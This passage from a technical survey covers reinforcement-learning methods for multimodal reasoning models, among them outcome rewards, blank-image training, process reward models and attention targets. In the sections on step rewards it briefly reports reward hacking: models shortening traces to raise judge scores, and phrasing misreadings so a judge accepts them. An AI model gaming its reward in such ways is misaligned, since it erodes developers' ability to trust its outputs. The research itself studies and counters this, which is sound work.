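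If one of the three correct rollouts swapped the labels, every token of its false statement "angle A is 60°" receives +1.29, the same as the true readings in the other two. If one of the five wrong rollouts read both angles correctly but then treated the triangle as equilateral, its true readings receive −0.77. According to *ASTERISM* (2026), the same holds for DAPO, another widely used algorithm.

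The size of the advantage depends on how hard the question is for the model. With a fraction $p$ of the rollouts correct, the formulas become

$$\hat A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

A single correct rollout among eight receives an advantage of +2.65, while seven correct ones receive +0.38 each. A lucky answer to a hard question is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a sound solution to an easy one. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. Meng and colleagues discarded such groups. When they kept them instead, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed almost to zero.

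One reinforced falsehood need not matter, because the same statement may appear in other rollouts that fail. Let $q$ be the fraction of correct answers among the rollouts that contain a given statement. The average advantage of those rollouts is

$$\frac{q-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

Misreading angle A as 50° and then subtracting correctly never gives 80°, so $q=0$ and the misreading receives −0.77 on average. Swapping the labels doesn't change the answer, so $q$ is the same as for the correct reading, and training treats the two readings alike. A problem that asked for the exterior angle at A could separate them, because the swap would then produce a wrong answer.

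An outcome reward discourages a hallucination only to the extent that the hallucination makes a correct answer less likely. This effect would be weak on questions like those in *MM-THEBench*, where perception errors were common but seldom led to wrong answers.

### Training with blank or random images

Since the reward is computed without the image, a model might improve even when trained without the right one. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) by damaging the training data in one of three ways: replacing every image with a blank, replacing each image with a random one from the dataset, or deleting the conditions and question from the text. The deletion sometimes left only an instruction such as "answer the question step by step", although many diagrams still showed the given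 values and marked the unknown.

The answer key stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL at 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO, five rollouts per question, on the 2,100 training problems of Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams. They then tested every model on intact questions and images from four mathematical benchmarks:

| Model | Training data | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | WeMath | Average |
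|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | No GRPO | 18.19% | 34.82% | 51.40% | 54.48% | 39.72% |
| 3B | Intact | 22.73% | 37.72% | 58.40% | 60.11% | 44.74% |
| 3B | Blank images | 20.95% | 35.10% | 56.40% | 56.55% | 42.25% |
| 3B | Random images | 20.86% | 35.76% | 58.00% | 55.17% | 42.45% |
| 3B | Text removed | 19.97% | 35.53% | 58.50% | 55.34% | 42.34% |
| 7B | No GRPO | 27.70% | 45.20% | 67.00% | 63.68% | 50.89% |
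| 7B | Intact | 28.13% | 47.56% | 70.00% | 68.39% | 53.52% |
| 7B | Blank images | 28.39% | 48.86% | 68.50% | 66.84% | 53.15% |
| 7B | Random images | 27.27% | 49.90% | 71.40% | 68.33% | 54.23% |
| 7B | Text removed | 26.81% | 49.39% | 70.10% | 67.76% | 53.51% |

At 3 billion parameters, each kind of damaged data gave about half the average gain of intact data. At 7 billion, blank images gave 86% of the intact-data gain, and random images gave the highest average. That lead is too weak to show that random images are better than correct ones, because it is only 0.7 points, with one score per configuration and no error bars, and the model trained on random images scored slightly below the untrained model on MathVision. The safer interpretation is that the larger model gained about as much from any of the four datasets.

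A model can learn from blank images because it sometimes answers correctly anyway. The 7B model started at 9.7% accuracy on Geometry3K with blank images. At that rate, at most about 40% of groups of five rollouts would contain a correct answer, but a lone success would receive an advantage of +2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these successes contain sound textual reasoning despite an invented diagram. Rewarding them strengthens the reasoning, while most other invented diagrams lead to wrong answers and go unrewarded. The 7B model's accuracy on the blank-image problems rose to 14.1%, while the smaller model's rose from 7.6% to 10.4%.

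The detailed MathVerse scores fit this account. Training the 7B model on intact data raised accuracy by 5 points on problems whose text contains most of the information, but by less than 1 point on those Zhang and colleagues call vision intensive.

The pattern held for two other training sets. With MMR1-V0, a collection of 7,000 visual mathematics problems, the 7B model averaged 55.31% after normal training and 54.79% after training on blank images. With CLEVR, a set of questions about rendered scenes of simple objects, it averaged 51.93% after normal training and 52.37% after training on blank images. Both comparisons used the same four mathematical benchmarks, so even the CLEVR results provide little evidence about whether training on blank images would improve performance on visual questions outside mathematics.

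The 7B model trained on blank images still depended heavily on images at test time, as did the normally trained one. When Zhang and colleagues blanked the test images, the accuracy of the model trained on blanks fell from 53.15% to 31.54%, and that of the normally trained model fell from 53.52% to 30.68%. With the test images intact, the two models scored almost the same, so the improvement in accuracy came largely from something other than training on the right images.

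### Questions that require the image

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Same Reward, Different Skills* and looked for its limits. On Geometry3K, GRPO with real images raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 17.5% to 41.3%, averaged over three runs. Training with gray canvases instead of the images produced 52% of that gain. The share was about the same on questions where the untrained model already stated a recognizable answer, so the gain did not come simply from learning to state one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%.

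They then built questions that a model could hardly answer without looking at the image. Each question was about a plot of labelled points, such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" They also made a second version of each plot, moving the point in question but leaving the question unchanged. They rewarded the model as usual, for a correct answer and format. On plots with 20 points, more than any in training, the 7B model improved from 42.5% to 87.5% after 100 steps. Over four runs, models trained for 30 steps on real images scored 35 percentage points higher on these plots than models trained on gray canvases, which gained almost nothing.

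In a third condition, Ye and colleagues kept the images but added captions from which the model could read the answer. Training rewards again came close to the maximum. But when the model was tested without captions, its score for finding the right point had risen by only 12 points, compared with 32 after training on the images alone. The shortcut in the prompt weakened the visual skill the model learned, even though the reward was the same in both cases.

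This shows that reinforcement learning on answers can teach a model to use images if earning the reward requires it, contrary to the strongest reading of the blank-image results. However, the plots are a narrow test, and training on them alone lowered MathVista accuracy from 68.2% to 53.2% after 30 steps. Training on a mixture of one-third plots and two-thirds ordinary questions kept MathVista accuracy at 69.6% and still achieved over 80% of the improvement on the plots.

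Tasks that require repeated looking may have a similar effect. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models as agents that act over many turns in four environments, then tested them on visual questions about those environments. Accuracy improved, and the language model's layers gave more attention to visual tokens. After training, small classifiers could also recover more visual information from those layers, but the image encoder's output stayed about as informative as before.

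Keeping real images in the training data does not guarantee that a model gets better at reading them. In two long runs on Geometry3K, Ye and colleagues also trained the image encoder. Benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but the rate of correctly reading a named point's coordinates in both versions of a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%. These runs differed from the shorter ones in several ways, so the length of training may not be the cause. In the 7B model, ordinary training on real images slightly improved coordinate reading.

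Both groups trained only Qwen2.5-VL models, which may be unusual. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or incorrect. A gain from blank images could partly reflect abilities that almost any reinforcement learning would bring out in Qwen models.

### Higher accuracy with more hallucination

Pan and colleagues measured reasoning and hallucination in the same models. Plain GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 5.6 points on MathVista and 4.5 points on MMVU, a set of expert-level questions about videos. It lowered the score from 46.5% to 42.3% on VideoHallucer, a hallucination test for video, and slightly, from 84.4% to 83.6%, on POPE. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the scores on both hallucination tests, so the harm is not specific to reinforcement learning.

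They attribute hallucination under reinforcement learning to three causes and propose a remedy for each. The first is visual misinterpretation, in which the model either begins with a false description and builds on it, or describes the image too broadly and treats an irrelevant detail as evidence. The second is limited exploration. A positive advantage makes the sampled token more probable and its alternatives less so, so repeated training on questions the model already answers well can make it overconfident. The third is conflict between training samples, where an update on one question changes the model's response to an unrelated one.

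The conflict has a mathematical description. Let $x_u$ be the question used for an update and $x_o$ another question, and let $z$ be the model's logits, the scores that the softmax turns into token probabilities. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the change in log-probabilities on the other question is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx\eta\,M(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,\nabla_z\log\pi(y_u\mid x_u)\,\hat A_u ,$$

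where $y_u$ is the sampled response, $\hat A_u$ its advantage, and $M(x_o)$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. With $J_o$ and $J_u$ the matrices of derivatives of the two questions' logits with respect to the model's parameters, the factor $K$ equals $J_oJ_u^{\top}$. This factor, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how far a parameter change that affects one question also affects the other. It can be large for two questions with nothing in common in meaning. An advantage of +1.29 for a false description of the triangle could then alter what the model writes about a different picture.

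Computing the full kernel takes a lot of compute, so Pan and colleagues use the cosine similarity between gradients at the final layer. An additional loss pushes apart pairs of questions whose similarity is above a threshold and pulls together pairs below it. It does this whether or not the questions are related, so similarity stays in a middle range and doesn't reflect meaning.

For exploration, they sample 64 responses to each question and train only on the half of the questions with the most variable rewards. With a reward of 1 or 0 the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when the model answers correctly half the time. Removing one remedy at a time gave these results:

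| Training | MMVU | VideoHallucer | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.6% | 46.5% | 84.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 62.1% | 42.3% | 83.6% |
| All three remedies | 65.6% | 50.8% | 88.7% |
| Without question selection | 64.3% | 49.4% | 87.5% |
| Without the conflict loss | 63.8% | 48.3% | 86.8% |
| Without the caption reward | 63.3% | 48.6% | 86.6% |
| Without captions | 62.6% | 47.6% | 85.2% |

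The full method reduced hallucination without any attention guidance and without lowering mathematical accuracy, scoring 69.4% on MathVista against 69.3% for plain GRPO. Each remedy contributed, but every version that left some out still hallucinated less than the original model. The results support the remedies more strongly than the diagnosis, because a conflict loss could help for other reasons and Pan and colleagues do not count how many hallucinations each cause produces.

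The remedy for visual misinterpretation is to have the model plan where to look and write a caption before it reasons. A separate language model then receives the question and the caption, but not the image, and the caption earns a reward if that model answers correctly. Unlike plain GRPO, this gives the model some direct incentive to describe the image accurately. But the reward still depends on a correct answer, so a caption that swapped the two angles of the triangle would still earn the reward, because the language model would arrive at 80° either way.

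## Rewarding the written reasoning steps

Process supervision can penalize a swapped label even when the answer is right. Researchers first developed it for text-only mathematics, where its clearest benefit was fewer mistakes in the reasoning traces.

### Process supervision in text-only mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and the trace error rate, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contained at least one mistake, according to human annotators. An outcome reward does not penalize these mistakes because the final answer is correct.

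One version of the model learned from final answers alone. Over several rounds, it generated solutions and was fine-tuned on those with the right answer. Another version learned to imitate solutions written by people. This counts as process supervision because every step is a training target, although nobody scores the model's own steps. The two versions had similar answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%, but the answer-trained model had a trace error rate of 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the model that imitated people's solutions. In one case, the answer-trained model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in its trace that there are "2 days in a day".

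The trace figures are imprecise. If both annotators had to find a mistake, the 19.8% would fall to 7.9% and the 11.4% to 4.8%. If one annotator was enough, they would rise to 31.7% and 18.0%.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models. An outcome reward model predicts, from the trace so far, whether the final answer will be right. The process reward model learned from annotators who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. They used these models as rewards, and also to choose the best of 96 sampled solutions:

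| Starting model | Training signal | Chooses the solution | Trace error | Answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | Final answer | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Prompted with examples | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Final answer | Outcome reward model | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
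| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Once the model had learned from human solutions, the choice of reward made almost no difference to trace error. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77% of the time, perhaps because recognizing a bad step is easier than computing the right answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. That condition does not hold for image questions like the triangle problem.

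*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more human feedback. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of the solutions were wrong ones that the current process reward model rated highly, chosen because each was sure to contain a step the model had scored incorrectly.

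"Let's Verify Step by Step" used a process reward model to estimate the probability that each step of a solution was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. The highest-scoring of up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 samples each, the process reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

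The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison alone does not show that the step labels made the difference. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them. Step labels worked better than whole-solution labels at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think this also explains why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference in answer accuracy, since a small number of step labels performs about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

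OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presents these results as good for safety as well as accuracy. It argues that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, while an outcome reward may reinforce reasoning that they would reject. Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, which is called an alignment tax. OpenAI describes the tax here as negative, at least in mathematics, because process supervision also improved performance.

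The experiment supports the claim about accuracy better than the claim about training, because Lightman and colleagues left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged and used the reward model only to choose among them. Uesato and colleagues provide the evidence that process supervision changes what a model writes, but much of it supports imitating human solutions.

### From a trace to a step judge

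To apply the idea to images, the trainer first splits each trace into steps, usually at line breaks or numbered markers, and labels each step good or bad. A process reward model, or step judge, then learns to predict each step's label from the image, the question and the trace up to that point. Finally, the trainer uses the model's scores either to rank finished answers or as a reward in reinforcement learning.

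*LeanPRM* (2026) reports that labels for reasoning steps mostly come from human annotators or sampled continuations, but it derives its own from formal proof checking. A proof checker cannot read a drawing, so this method is little help in labeling perception steps.

Human labels are affordable for a test set but less so for training. For *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) paid 13 people roughly $37 a day each for three days to label 26,950 steps, or about five cents a step. Labelling the two million steps in their training set at the same rate would have cost over $100,000 and taken nearly 2,900 person-days.

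Continuation labelling replaces the annotator with the answer key. The trainer cuts the trace after step $i$, lets the model finish the solution several times, and computes

$$mc_i=\frac{\text{continuations that reach the correct answer}}{\text{continuations sampled}} .$$

Suppose a trainer samples 16 continuations from each of four openings to the triangle problem, where A is 40°, B is 60° and the answer is 80°:

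| Opening of the trace | True? | Continuations reaching 80° | $mc$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Angle A is 40°" | Yes | 14 | 0.88 |
| "Angle A is 60°" | No | 9 | 0.56 |
| "Angle A is 60° and angle B is 40°" | No | 15 | 0.94 |
| "Angle A is 50°" | No | 1 | 0.06 |

After "angle A is 60°", the model assigns the remaining label, 40°, to angle B in nine continuations and gets the right sum. Once both labels are swapped, only an arithmetic mistake can make the answer wrong, so the completely false opening scores higher than the true one. After "angle A is 50°", the model rechecks the drawing and corrects itself in only one continuation.

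Wang and colleagues count a step as correct if $mc_i>0$, so all four openings would receive a good label. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the 50° reading but accept the swap. It would also reject many correct steps in hard problems, where even a sound start seldom leads to the right answer. Wang and colleagues tried thresholds, and the resulting judge was worse.

Chance causes further labelling errors. If the model recovers from a false step 5% of the time, at least one of 16 continuations will succeed in 56% of cases, and the step will be labelled good. If a true step leads to the right answer 10% of the time, all 16 continuations will fail in about 19% of cases.

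A strong model can also label the steps directly. In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave each step to OpenAI's o4-mini along with the image. On incorrect samples, its labels agreed with continuation labels only about 20% of the time. Judges trained on the o4-mini labels chose better answers overall than judges trained on continuation labels, whether the threshold was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The o4-mini labels also contain errors, since that model can misread an image too, but they don't depend on whether a solution can still reach the correct answer after a misreading.

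### Ranking answers with VisualPRM

VisualPRM is an 8-billion-parameter step judge trained on continuation labels. For each question, Wang and colleagues sampled four solutions, split them into at most 12 steps, and generated 16 continuations per step. The dataset has about 400,000 solutions and two million steps, so the labels required some 32 million continuations. About 10% of the steps were labelled incorrect, compared with 29% in a separate test set labelled by people. Lenient continuation labels may explain part of this gap, but the test solutions also came from other models and partly from harder questions.

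The judge receives the image and the question, along with the steps one at a time. It scores each step by the probability it gives to a plus sign rather than a minus sign, and a solution's score is the average of its step scores. Averaging worked better than taking the lowest or the highest step score.

Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per question, kept the one with the highest score, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic and academic subjects:

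| Model answering | One solution | Best of eight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 29.5% | 37.5% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 45.1% | 3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8% | 41.2% | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9% | 45.8% | 8.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4% | 50.7% | 6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0% | 51.9% | 5.9 |

Much of the gain comes from having eight attempts. For InternVL2.5-8B, the judge's choice beat a majority vote over eight solutions by 2.4 points, so the vote alone would have provided about 6 of the 8.4 points. The judge also beat an outcome reward model by 1.5 points. With 128 samples, its lead grew to 3.1 points over the vote and 4.3 over the outcome reward model. *InternVL3* (2025) also used VisualPRM to choose the best of several responses.

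The judge is less impressive at detecting individual errors. It scored 62.0 on VisualProcessBench, a human-labelled test set, using a measure that averages performance on correct and incorrect steps. Random guessing scores 50, and GPT-4o scored 60.3. InternVL2.5-8B, used as a judge without special training, scored 48.0 because it marked nearly every step as correct.

A judge appears to need training on perception errors to find them. Ong and colleagues built a test with 1,000 true descriptions of puzzle images and 1,000 versions with one subtle error each. Their 7-billion-parameter judge scored 70.3. When they left perception errors out of its training, the score fell to 33.3, which is what a judge gets by approving every description. Perception errors made up 86% of the errors in their full training set, but this share may not hold for other tasks because two-thirds of the examples were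 abstract visual puzzles.

### Penalizing a sudden drop in score

A judge that is good at ranking existing responses can still work poorly as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it overrates. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) documents this problem in URSA-8B, a mathematics model with its own step judge.

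The judge learned partly from continuation labels and partly from about 302,000 solutions with planted misreadings. To make these, Gemini 1.5 Flash took a correct solution, replaced one condition with a similar one, continued the reasoning, and labelled every later step as wrong. The labels for planted errors do not depend on the answer, so they avoid the main weakness of continuation labels. Swapping the angles at A and B would count as an error. On geometry problems from MathVista, the judge picked a correct solution out of 32 for 87.2% of problems, compared with 83.2% when it trained without planted misreadings.

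The researchers then tried two obvious ways of adding the judge to GRPO. One added the average step score to the outcome reward, and the other rewarded each step with its own score. Both led to lower final test accuracy than plain GRPO and to shorter responses with fewer steps. They attribute the shortening to the judge's training labels. Continuations rarely succeed after the first error, so late steps in wrong solutions mostly have negative labels, and the judge learned to give late steps lower scores. A model can then raise its average score by writing fewer late steps.

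During training, however, the judge remained about as good as before at picking the best of several solutions and at spotting wrong ones. Their method, PS-GRPO, therefore ignores the level of the scores and looks for a sudden fall. With $r_j$ the score of step $j$, the largest relative drop between neighbouring steps is

$$\delta=\max_j\frac{r_j-r_{j+1}}{r_j},$$

and the reward for a rollout is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } \delta<0.3,\\ 0.5 & \text{if the answer is correct and } \delta\ge 0.3,\\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

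Suppose two rollouts reach correct answers, the first with step scores of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.50, and the second with 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The first has the higher average, but its score falls by 42% at the last step, so its reward is 0.5. The second never falls by more than about 9% and receives the full reward. A gradual decline over a long trace therefore does not reduce the reward, which removes the incentive to stop early.

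The penalty doesn't always discourage a flagged trace. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with three correct answers, each correct rollout had an advantage of +1.29. If the judge flags one of them, its advantage falls to +0.44 and that of the other two rises to +1.60. Training still makes the flagged trace more probable, but by a smaller amount. If seven of the eight answers are correct and one of those seven is flagged, the flagged rollout's advantage is −0.90, so training makes it less probable. The method therefore discourages bad reasoning mostly on questions the model can already answer. It may also miss a misreading in the first step, because there is no earlier score to compare with.

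With the same data and number of rollouts, PS-GRPO improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 6.8% relative to the starting model, against 3.1% for plain GRPO. Relying more heavily on the judge reduced average accuracy, from 58.2% when flagged rollouts received half the reward to 56.3% when they received none. These results measure answer accuracy, so they do not establish that the traces became more truthful about the images.

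### Checking the visual facts in a trace

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, aim at visual errors specifically. Before training, Gemini writes a structured description of each image that lists objects, attributes and spatial relations. Li and colleagues also store one reference response per question, the best of several sampled from the model. During training, a language model that cannot see the image receives the description and two traces, the new rollout and the reference, and decides which is more faithful. The reward is

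$$R=S_{\text{vis}}\,(0.9\,S_{\text{answer}}+0.1\,S_{\text{format}}),$$

where $S_{\text{vis}}$ is 1 if the rollout wins the comparison and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earns nothing if the trace loses.

They compared traces instead of scoring them directly because a judge that scored single traces was unreliable on partly correct ones. On 100 responses to geometry problems, the best pairwise judge agreed with people about perception errors over 88% of the time. In the triangle example, the description would place 40° at corner A, so the swapped trace should lose to an accurate reference. Because the check is relative, however, a trace with one misreading can still pass if the reference contains worse errors.

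Li and colleagues trained on 4,728 examples and compared the results with plain GRPO on the same data:

| Model | Training | HallusionBench | MathVerse (vision only) | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 63.8% | 42.6% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 66.7% | 45.9% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PaLMR | 70.9% | 47.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | None | 69.1% | 49.4% | 75.1% |
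| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GRPO | 70.1% | 49.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | PaLMR | 71.5% | 51.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 73.5% | not reported | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO | 75.3% | 60.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PaLMR | 75.2% | 60.0% | 78.3% |

Compared with GRPO, PaLMR's check of visual facts raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 4.2 points on HallusionBench and 1.6 on MathVerse, and lowered it by 0.3 on MathVista, which is close to no change. Attention guidance is supposed to achieve roughly the same result, and PaLMR achieves it without using attention, so a check on the text of the trace is a natural baseline for attention methods. However, HallusionBench grades answers, so the gain does not measure how many false statements remain in the traces.

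The advantage on HallusionBench disappears with Qwen3-VL-8B. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reference responses, which came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If nearly every rollout beats its reference, $S_{\text{vis}}$ is nearly always 1 and the reward reduces to plain GRPO's. Newer references might restore the effect, but the experiment does not rule out that a stronger model has less to gain.

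Multiplying by the visual score may not be essential either. Li and colleagues also tried adding it in a weighted sum, and giving a bonus to traces that were both faithful and correct. These versions scored slightly higher on MathVerse, at 48.1% and 48.2%, but their accuracy fluctuated more during training. The comparison doesn't include HallusionBench, where the difference would matter most.

Translating the image into words also limits the check. Geometry3K accounted for 25.4% of the questions that the model kept failing in training, and Li and colleagues think the spatial constraints in its diagrams are hard to express in text. The reward can also penalize a harmless difference in wording, such as "blue" where the description has "cyan".

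### Step rewards without a judge

Training a judge takes labels and computing power, and two recent methods do without one. Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, use continuation success directly as the reward. They cut each rollout after each of up to six steps, sample four continuations from every cut, and average the success rates. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct this way and tested it on four benchmarks of reasoning about videos:

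| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.30% |
| Fine-tuning on traces with marked steps | 53.83% |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome reward | 57.55% |
| Fine-tuning, then both rewards | 57.91% |
| Fine-tuning, then continuation reward | 59.72% |

The continuation reward beat the outcome reward by 2.2 points, but a group of four rollouts with six steps each needs 96 extra continuations per question. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra computation can cancel the benefit, as it did in Singh and colleagues' text-only comparison. The reward also has the main weakness of continuation labels, so a trace that swaps the angles scores as well as an accurate one.

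*StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) avoids extra sampling by reusing VisualPRM's data. For each question, it keeps one reference solution with the steps that VisualPRM labels as correct. A program compares the result of each step in a rollout with the reference results, in order, and the share that match becomes a process reward. Only rollouts with correct answers can receive this reward.

The matching takes little compute, but it compares results literally. Suppose the reference solution reads angle A as 40°, then angle B as 60°, then finds 80°, and each step's recorded result is only a number. A trace that correctly reads B first gives 60, 40, 80 and matches only two results, because the 40 comes too late. A trace that swaps the two values, with "angle B is 40°, angle A is 60°", gives 40, 60, 80 and matches all three even though both readings are wrong.

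Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 3.6 to 4.4 points higher in average accuracy on four benchmarks after StructReward training than before it. The full procedure also includes fine-tuning and teaches the model to judge its own rollouts and find planted errors. Li, Sun and Zhao report single runs and no comparison with outcome-only GRPO, so it is unknown how much the step reward contributed.

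### The case against step rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of its R1 reasoning model and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes DeepSeek's three reasons. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Finally, using a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, which requires the developer to keep retraining the reward model.

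Defining a step is probably the easiest of these to handle. URSA, ProcessThinker and StructReward all use solutions with explicit steps, and a visual claim such as "angle A is 40°" is a natural unit to check. How a solution is divided still affects the result, as Wu and colleagues concede, because a step that combines a true reading with a false one can have only one label.

Judging steps still seems difficult, given VisualPRM's score of 62.0 and the 20% agreement between labelling methods. Visual facts may be easier to judge than logical steps because they can be checked against a written description. That would explain why PaLMR's pairwise judge did well, although it was tested on only 100 responses, all to one kind of problem.

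The experiments with URSA support the warning about hacking, since both versions that used raw scores did worse than plain GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a similar failure with a learned helpfulness reward, where responses scored high while performance on complex reasoning declined. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally that a learned step judge reintroduces the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that rule-based answer checks had removed.

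PS-GRPO, PaLMR and StructReward limit the damage from a bad judge by giving little or no reward to rollouts with wrong answers, however well their steps score. Hacking is still possible when the answer is correct, because a model could learn to phrase a misreading in a way that the judge accepts. PaLMR also has a problem similar to the need for retraining, since its reference responses became outdated once the model being trained was stronger than the one that wrote them.

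Scoring steps may also seem a waste of effort if judges work best on whole answers. Ong and colleagues compared three ways of choosing answers with the same step judge. Scoring each complete solution at once beat averaging its step scores by 2 to 3 points. Repeatedly choosing the best next step was the worst method and sometimes did worse than using no judge, probably because the highest-scoring step is not always the best one to continue from. Uesato and colleagues had already found that selecting step by step raised answer error by 1 to 2 points in text.

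Whole-solution scoring is not always better. When Ong and colleagues tested VisualPRM, averaging its step scores beat whole-solution scoring by about a point. Even where whole-solution scoring won, the judge had trained on step labels, including labels for perception. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering, the 7-billion-parameter judge raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 50.0% to 54.0%, but only to 51.5% when it trained without perception errors. Step labels can therefore be worth collecting even if the judge scores only finished answers. However, using a single score for the whole solution as the reward would again give every token the same advantage.

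### What a judge of text cannot detect

All these methods evaluate what a model writes about an image, so they can reward a lucky guess as much as a correct reading. One model might write "angle A is 40°" because it read the label, and another because 40° is common in such problems. Even a judge with a perfect view of the drawing would approve both, since the statement is true. The reward would then reinforce guessing along with reading, although the same guess would fail on a drawing with a different angle. Models trained on blank images show that guesses can earn rewards often enough to affect training.

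Uesato and colleagues warned early on, in text-only work, that a written trace does not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning. Step judges may also rely heavily on the text. When VisualPRM chose among answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with no image input, accuracy on a set of text-only mathematics problems rose from 75.5% to 81.6%. At least part of VisualPRM's skill is therefore in recognizing sound mathematical writing, and a trace can be soundly written without being based on the picture.

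A model can also describe the image correctly and then fail to use a fact it stated. A good step judge could catch this, because the text contains both the fact and the later contradiction. The judge could not tell whether the model attended to corner A when it wrote "40°". That information is only in the network's internal computation, and attention weights are the part of it that researchers have most often tried to train.

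## Training attention toward marked image regions

A trainer who knows where in an image the evidence for an answer lies can use a box around it as a target for the model's attention. In the triangle problem, the boxes would go around the "40°" at corner A and the "60°" at corner B. Two methods from 2026, *Faithful-MR1* and EASE (introduced in *Attend to Evidence*), train reasoning models this way.

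### Turning boxes into targets

Visual tokens keep their positions on the image's grid, so a program can work out which ones a box covers. For example, a drawing might have 1,024 visual tokens, each covering a square 28 pixels wide. If a box around "40°" is 84 pixels wide and 56 high and lines up with the grid, it covers six tokens, or 0.6% of the image.

*Faithful-MR1* pools the tokens under all the boxes for a question and counts only the total attention on the pool. A model could meet this target by attending to a single token inside one box. EASE instead specifies how attention should spread. It centres a bell curve on each box, with standard deviations of a quarter of the box's width and height, and normalizes the curve's values at the token centres into a distribution $G_k$. With $K$ boxes and $N$ visual tokens, the target for visual token $v$ is

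$$P(v)=\frac{1-\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k(v)+\frac{\alpha}{N},\qquad \alpha=0.1 .$$

For the single box around "40°", the two middle tokens get about 24% each and the four outer ones about 10% each. The remaining 14% goes to the rest of the image, most of it spread evenly. When a question has two boxes, each gets half the bell-curve weight, even if one box is much larger.

In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) used an attention loss in supervised fine-tuning. They converted each box into an attention target by marking only the tokens along its centre line and then smoothing the result. This probably keeps the target away from the corners of the box, which often contain background.

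These targets don't record a region's content or which object it belongs to. In the triangle problem, the target covers both labels, so a rollout that swaps the labels can match the target as well as an accurate one.

### Who draws the boxes

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained on 8,080 questions with human-annotated boxes from an existing dataset. *Faithful-MR1* used Google's Gemini-3-Flash to draw the boxes. Gemini received the image, the question and the correct answer, with instructions to box only the objects needed to verify the answer. After filtering, this produced 6,000 examples for fine-tuning and 13,200 for reinforcement learning.

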